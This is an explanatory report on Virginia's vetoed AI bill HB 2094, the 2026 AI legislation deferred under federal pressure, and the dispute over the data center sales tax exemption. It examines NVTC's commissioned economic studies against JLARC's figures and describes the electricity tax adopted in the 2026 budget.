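Youngkin received HB 2094 on March 11, 2025. On March 19 his spokesperson would not say which way he was leaning, according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025). He vetoed the bill on March 24, the last day he could. Youngkin vetoed many bills that spring, nearly 160 by the law firm Gentry Locke's count.

Youngkin's veto message, *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), fills less than a page. It begins by citing Executive Order 30 and the task force as proof that he supported responsible AI governance. But the order covers only state agencies. Four days before the veto, the Washington Examiner quoted Maldonado raising another objection to relying on the task force. She wanted rules in legislation because those "don't expire depending on who's in office."

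Youngkin then argued that the bill would hurt the economy. Virginia had met a goal of helping to launch 10,000 startups by August 2024, and he predicted that the bill would undermine this growth by "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off." Vice President JD Vance had used similar words in Paris on February 11, when he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off," and R Street Institute had quoted them in its letter to Youngkin. Youngkin may have taken the phrase from the letter or the speech, or the similarity may be a coincidence.

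The startup figure is weak evidence for the prediction. Virginia's privacy act had been in force for about 20 months when the state reached its goal, so regulating technology companies had not prevented the growth. But the privacy act exempts most small firms, which HB 2094 would not have done.

Youngkin also argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel protect consumers. He did not name any statute or explain how these laws would apply to automated decisions. Libel law has little to do with hiring or lending, and Virginia's privacy act does not cover job applicants.

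He then called the bill's framework too rigid for such a fast-moving industry. The criticism had some merit because the General Assembly would have had to amend the law whenever its definitions became outdated. But companies could have met many of the bill's requirements by following outside standards, which are easier to revise than a statute.

Governor Youngkin's strongest reason for the veto was the burden on smaller firms and startups without large compliance departments, because the bill had no exemption for them. His veto message ends by arguing that government should enable innovators and that HB 2094 would reduce jobs, investment and access to new technology in Virginia.

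Youngkin did not mention the danger of conflicting state laws, although the U.S. Chamber had raised it with him. He also proposed no amendments, although Maldonado had told colleagues in February that she was open to more changes. An exemption for small firms would have dealt with his best objection, but his other reasons suggest that he rejected the whole approach and would have opposed the bill even with that exemption.

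On April 2, 2025, the House sustained the veto, though VPAP's *HB2094* (2025) gives no vote count. The bill had never come close to the two-thirds majority needed for an override.

### A narrower plan

During the campaign, Kovacevich had cited Colorado as a warning. Governor Jared Polis had signed that state's AI act with reservations, and legislators were already considering whether to weaken it. They introduced an amendment in the last days of their 2025 regular session but did not vote on it before the session ended, according to IAPP's *US state AI legislation* (2025). The act, which HB 2094 had followed, therefore remained unchanged that session.

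Virginia Democrats won the governorship and enlarged their House majority in November 2025. On November 14, Maldonado told the employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) that she would bring back HB 2094 in a narrower form, limited to health care and still including impact assessments. The original bill, by contrast, had exempted many uses of AI by health care providers.

She was cautious about going further, even without Youngkin. She said Democrats had lost control of the state the last time they passed a lot of legislation quickly. She did not commit to letting people sue companies, though she thought it might suit cases involving minors and companion chatbots. She also said too few people knew how to audit AI systems. Williams Mullen's *General Assembly “Hot Topic” Bills* (2026), a law firm's selective list of the session's results, does not include the health care version among its AI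 bills.

### Federal pressure and the 2026 session

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers "onerous." It called for a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program funds that states have left over after building internet connections. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reported that Virginia's total allocation was close to $1.5 billion. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs both the House technology committee and JCOTS, said more than $800 million was at risk.

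Hayes set three conditions for any AI bill in his committee. It could not conflict with the Consumer Data Protection Act, cost the state significant money not in the budget, or endanger the broadband funds. His own AI-related bills also failed to meet these conditions.

The committee put off several bills until 2027. Maldonado's HB 635 would have restricted chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves or others. Senator Tara Durant, a Republican, had a similar bill focused on minors. Senator Saddam Salim's SB 586, probably the closest of the three to HB 2094, would have made health insurers disclose how they use AI to manage claims and barred them from relying on AI alone for decisions.

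Maldonado had expected her chatbot bill to be safe because Trump's order let states regulate child safety. Then the White House warned Utah, a Republican state, about an AI child safety bill.

Salim told Cardinal News (2026) that colleagues were using the federal order as a "smoke screen" for moving slowly, and that Virginia could have sued if the administration withheld money. Hayes's comments to VPM News partly support him. Hayes said many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, which would have been a reason to delay them under any president. Still, legislators whose bills failed mostly blamed the order, and $800 million was a lot to risk on a lawsuit.

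Governor Spanberger's office told VPM News that it was working with sponsors so that AI bills would take account of the broadband money and her goal of making Virginia the top state for business.

The bills that passed mostly concerned studying AI or using it in schools. Williams Mullen lists two as signed into law. One directed JCOTS to report by November 1, 2026, on whether independent organizations could credibly verify the safety of AI models. The other called for guidance on AI in schools and set up a pilot program. Legislators also voted unanimously for an AI safety advisory board, new state programs against AI fraud, and a JLARC study of AI policies at public colleges. None of these measures imposed duties on private companies like those in HB 2094.

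Youngkin's veto message did not mention the argument about conflicting state laws, but the Trump administration adopted it. In spring 2026 the administration published recommendations for a national framework that would override what it called "a patchwork of conflicting state laws." Some members of Congress wanted rules closer to Maldonado's. Cardinal News reported that Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, co-sponsored a privacy bill that would require companies to disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions.

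NVTC has no known public position on any of these AI bills or on Trump's order. Chamber of Progress and TechNet submitted comments on the chatbot bills for a February 4 hearing, but NVTC did not, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 02/04/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026). The postponed bills can come up again when the General Assembly returns in January 2027.

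## Data center taxes and NVTC's economic case, 2010 to 2026

NVTC has been far more open about data centers, the buildings full of servers that run websites, cloud services and AI systems. It has argued publicly for years that Virginia should keep its data center tax exemption, and it commissions economic studies of the industry.

### How the exemption works

Virginia's data center tax break began in 2008, when Governor Tim Kaine signed a bill meant to bring a large employer to Mecklenburg County, in rural southern Virginia. Legislators expected the break to cost $1.54 million, according to Cardinal News (2026). The broader exemption dates from 2010.

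To qualify, a data center operator signs an agreement with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), the state's business recruitment agency. Cville Right Now, a Charlottesville news outlet, gives the minimums as $150 million in investment and 50 jobs paying at least 150 percent of the local average wage. The operator and its tenants can then buy servers, routers, cooling equipment, backup generators and the software that runs them without paying sales tax. The exemption doesn't cover the building or software sold separately. It does cover replacement equipment, and operators often replace their servers about every five years.

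The exemption ends in 2035, though a 2023 law lets operators that invest tens of billions of dollars keep it until 2040 or 2050.

Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) put the cost of the exemption at $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives $1.94 billion for the same year, which includes lost local revenue. The difference is close to what the 1 percent local sales tax would have raised on the $33.2 billion of exempt purchases, so the lower figure is probably the state's share. Fifty-six companies reported a benefit, an average of about $35 million each. The companies supplied these numbers, and the state did not check them.

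### The studies NVTC commissions

Mangum Economics, a consulting firm near Richmond, produces NVTC's studies. The series began in January 2016, and the second edition, in 2018, already stressed the importance of tax incentives, according to Mission Critical's *Virginia's Data Centers Have A Significant Economic Impact*. In the sixth edition, *The Impact of Data Centers on Virginia's State and Local Economies* (2026), Mangum advertises that its studies in four other states were "instrumental in the passage of industry-specific legislation."

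NVTC (2026) released the study on March 3, naming Dominion Energy, a fuel management company and the economic development offices of Fairfax and Loudoun counties as lead sponsors. The developer CloudHQ and Prince William County's economic development office also contributed. Dominion sells electricity to data centers, CloudHQ builds them and the counties tax them. The study's numbers may still be sound, but all of its funders benefit from the industry's growth.

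Mangum used IMPLAN, a common model of how industries buy from one another. The model starts with direct effects, which are the people who build and run data centers and the money spent on that work. It then estimates indirect effects, the business that goes to suppliers such as a Virginia maker of electrical equipment. Finally, it adds induced effects, which come from workers spending their wages on things like rent and groceries. The study gives these results for 2025:

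| | Jobs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Data center construction | 36,700 | $8.8 billion |
| Data center operations | 17,900 | $13.4 billion |
| Supplier and household effects of construction | 21,260 | $4.6 billion |
| Supplier and household effects of operations | 37,020 | $13.1 billion |
| Total | 112,880 | $40.0 billion |

Excluding construction itself, more than half of the jobs are in the last three rows before the total, so the total depends heavily on the model's multipliers. The study estimates 3.1 jobs in Virginia for every job in a data center, again excluding construction. The previous edition estimated 4.5, and the one before that 5.1. At the 4.5 ratio, the same 17,900 operating jobs would make the total about 25,000 higher. Mangum thinks the ratio fell because data centers have become more efficient and now buy more from suppliers outside Virginia, but it says the exact reasons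 are hard to isolate.

### NVTC's figures and JLARC's

In 2023, JLARC, the General Assembly's audit agency, directed its staff to study the industry. The resulting report, JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), gives smaller figures:

| | NVTC, for 2025 | JLARC, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 112,880 | 74,000 |
| Pay and benefits, or labor income | $8.9 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Economic activity | $40.0 billion in output | $9.1 billion in GDP |

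The last row compares output with GDP. Output adds up all sales, including sales from one business to another, while GDP counts only the value each business adds. Suppose a data center company pays a Virginia builder $100 million, and the builder spends $60 million of it on materials made in Virginia. Output is $160 million, because it counts the materials twice, once when the builder buys them and again in the price of the building. GDP is at most $100 million, with $40 million added by the builder and up to $60 million by its suppliers. NVTC's $40 billion therefore doesn't mean the industry adds four times as much to the economy as JLARC found.

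The job figures are easier to compare. NVTC's is about 50 percent higher than JLARC's, and much of the gap may come from its later date. Companies using the exemption invested $80 billion in fiscal 2024 and 2025, up from $37 billion in the two years before. NVTC's *Virginia data centers supported 78,140 jobs and $31.4 billion in economic output* (2024) gives an estimate for 2023 that is close to JLARC's. However, Mangum warns against comparing editions of the report because the methods change.

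Both studies also show that much of the employment depends on continued building. JLARC reported that a typical data center has about 50 full-time workers once it opens, but about 1,500 at the height of construction. If Virginia stopped adding data centers, most of the construction jobs would disappear, even if every existing center stayed open. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University's CARE, calls jobs "the most misused number in the debate."

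### Did JLARC confirm "substantial net economic benefits"?

NVTC was partly right when it said, in its March 9, 2026, statement against ending the exemption early, that studies by JLARC and the Department of Taxation had "confirmed" that the exemption brings Virginia "substantial net economic benefits."

JLARC found that data centers benefit the economy, mostly during construction. In 2019 it estimated that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. If that is right, most of the jobs exist because of the exemption. But the estimate is old, and the industry's own statements are weak evidence for it because the exemption saves the companies so much money.

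The Virginia Department of Taxation estimated that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 would produce $5.35 billion in state and local taxes over five years, against $3.23 billion in exempted tax. Localities would receive $3.63 billion of the $5.35 billion. The state would receive $1.72 billion, or about 53 cents for each dollar of tax exempted.

Even the combined surplus of $2.1 billion overstates the exemption's benefit, because it includes revenue from data centers that would have come without it. When the department adjusted for these centers using JLARC's 90 percent estimate, the net gain fell to nearly $1.3 billion.

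JLARC's own estimates for the state budget are less favorable. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026) reported a JLARC estimate that the state got back 48 cents in revenue for every dollar exempted. It also reported that the exemption produced more jobs per $1 million than any other state incentive except grants. In November 2026, JLARC staff put the return at 22 cents, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). Companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 through 2025, and the activity attracted by the exemption generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes. The 22-cent estimate also leaves out local taxes.

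JLARC found that data centers supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with fairly mature data center markets. A county with many data centers can therefore gain substantially while the state loses money.

NVTC's claim that data centers pay more than $1.5 billion a year in state taxes, "even after incentives," seems too high. It includes Mangum's estimate of $929 million in sales tax. At the state rate of 4.3 percent, that would require about $21.6 billion in taxable purchases, more than half of the equipment Mangum estimates data centers bought in 2024. Yet JLARC found that about 90 percent of the industry uses the sales tax exemption, and companies using it reported only $906 million in taxable equipment for fiscal 2024. Data centers that don't qualify would account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

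The job and revenue figures also don't account for the industry's effects on electricity bills and nearby residents. JLARC found that data centers currently pay their full share of electricity costs, but it forecast that Virginia's demand for power would double within ten years if nothing constrained it, mainly because of data centers. It estimated that a typical Dominion household could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation. A third of data centers are near homes, and some neighbors complain of constant low-frequency noise.

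JLARC told legislators they could extend the exemption to sustain the industry's growth, let it expire to slow that growth, replace it with a partial exemption, or attach environmental and other conditions. It did not recommend simply keeping the exemption. NVTC's statement fairly describes jobs and investment, but it is misleading if readers take "net" to mean that the state budget gains overall, or that JLARC had weighed the higher electricity bills and decided the benefits justified them.

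### The 2026 budget dispute

In February 2026, the Senate proposed ending the data center tax exemption on January 1, 2027. The House of Delegates wanted to keep it but require data centers to meet environmental conditions from July 2027, according to VACo, the state's association of counties. As a result, the two chambers' budgets differed by roughly $1 billion in revenue, according to Cardinal News' *To end data center tax incentives early or not* (2026).

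L. Louise Lucas, the Democrat who chairs the Senate's budget committee, led the campaign for repeal. She wanted data centers to "pay their fair share" and argued that the money would help make life more affordable for Virginians. Scott Surovell, the Senate majority leader, told reporters that households and other customers also pay for the power lines and power plants that data centers need, according to Henrico Citizen's *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*.

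NVTC responded on March 9 by asking senators to drop the plan and keep the exemption until 2035. Its argument was mostly about trust. Jennifer Taylor, its chief executive, warned that changing the law "with very little runway" would damage Virginia's credibility. Greg Baroni, then its chair, said the technology economy depended on "policy stability and long-term investment certainty." The statement did not mention the exemption's cost or data centers' possible effect on electricity bills.

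The argument about stability has some merit. JLARC found that companies usually consider costs over 15 to 20 years when choosing a site. Those that had already built in Virginia expected to replace their servers tax-free until 2035, and they can't move a finished building. These are reasons not to end the exemption abruptly, but they have little bearing on whether to offer the same terms to data centers not yet under construction.

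NVTC also warned that other states and countries were competing for the investment. The worry was reasonable, since JLARC found in 2024 that most of Virginia's rivals had similar exemptions. Some of those states have since become less welcoming to data centers. The Commonwealth Institute, a Richmond think tank that studies the state budget, counted at least 14 other states that had considered ending or limiting data center development. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas proposed abolishing his state's exemption. Virginia would risk losing less investment by taking similar steps if more states took them too.

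The House and Governor Abigail Spanberger wanted to keep the exemption. Spanberger's office told the Associated Press that she was wary of "going back on Virginia's commitments" to companies that had invested there (Diaz and Levy, 2026). She later warned that operators might sue for breach of contract. Luke Torian, the House's chief budget negotiator, stressed Virginia's reputation with business, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia General Assembly continues debate over sales and use tax exemption* (2026).

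The regular session ended without a budget. In May, dozens of unionized electricians who build data centers came to a Senate committee meeting to defend the exemption, WMRA (2026) reported. Lucas replied that 2,500 more jobs would mean about 40 more data centers, and that there was no way to supply their power and water.

On June 16, senators offered to keep the exemption if data centers paid an "impact fee" tied to their diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). The fee would have raised $1.7 billion over two years. The two chambers agreed instead to tax electricity use, which Spanberger said she had first proposed that spring. The chambers passed the budget on June 22, by 23–16 in the Senate and 71–22 in the House. A week later they accepted the governor's amendments, and the budget became law in time for the new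 fiscal year on July 1, as Virginia Scope (2026) reported.

### The electricity tax

Data centers now pay a tax of $0.011 for each kilowatt-hour they use. Those that generate their own power must report how much they use and pay the tax directly, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

A data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, and the electricity tax on that is about $9.6 million. The exemption saves an operator roughly $58 million on $1 billion of servers, equal to about six years of that tax.

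The state can keep only $600 million a year, which it would collect on about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. It must refund anything above that to operators in proportion to what they paid. If data centers used 20 percent more electricity, the state would collect $720 million and return a sixth of it. The 100-megawatt site would get back about $1.6 million. Once collections reach the cap, further growth in electricity use lowers the effective tax rate and brings the state no extra money, even though rising demand was one of the main reasons for the tax.

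The tax also recovers less than half of the exemption's cost. State finance staff expected the exemption to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 and as much as $1.79 billion by fiscal 2032 (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*). Senator Danica Roem, a Democrat from Prince William County, called the exemption a subsidy for "corporate greed" and plans to propose repeal again in 2027. Victoria Higgins of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network Action Fund criticized the budget for "offering more studies instead of solutions."

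Josh Levi, who heads the Data Center Coalition, said the "unnecessary new taxes" would raise costs and drive away investment. NVTC has made no known public response. The two groups have shared a lobbyist, but Levi was speaking for the coalition. The budget included the exemption until 2035 that NVTC had asked for in March, along with a tax that NVTC had not discussed in its March statement.

### Siting, energy and disclosure

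The budget also requires data centers in areas where water is scarce to use more efficient cooling by July 2032. The state's environmental agency must write noise limits for data centers by the end of 2029, with penalties of up to $32,000 a day for violations starting in 2030.

Legislators considered separate bills in 2026 on where companies may build data centers, how they report water use and what backup generators they may run. NVTC has no known position on any of them, but it defends the industry's environmental record in the Mangum study, which includes a section on "myths." The study's case on water is fairly strong. It says, citing JLARC, that 83 percent of Virginia's data centers use no more water than a large office building. For electricity, it relies on the national figure for 2023, when data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's power. This figure is a poor guide to Virginia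 because Northern Virginia alone has a quarter of the data center capacity in the Americas, according to JLARC.

### The review of the exemption

As part of the compromise, the General Assembly told its Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy to study the exemption and other ways of raising money from data centers. The subcommittee's six delegates and six senators must also consider environmental effects, other states' policies and AI's effect on employment. Their recommendations are due by December 15, 2026, according to the Virginia House Appropriations Committee's *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy*.

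At its first meeting, in August, the subcommittee elected Torian chair and Lucas vice-chair (WTVR, 2026), putting the two sides of the budget dispute in charge of the review. Their October 26 meeting was tense, according to Kutner's *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting on data center* (2026). But support for the industry may be weakening in the House too. Delegate Vivian Watts, who chairs the House Finance Committee, called the industry "a Trojan horse and maybe not the gift horse we thought it was" and said legislators now had "leverage we never had before."
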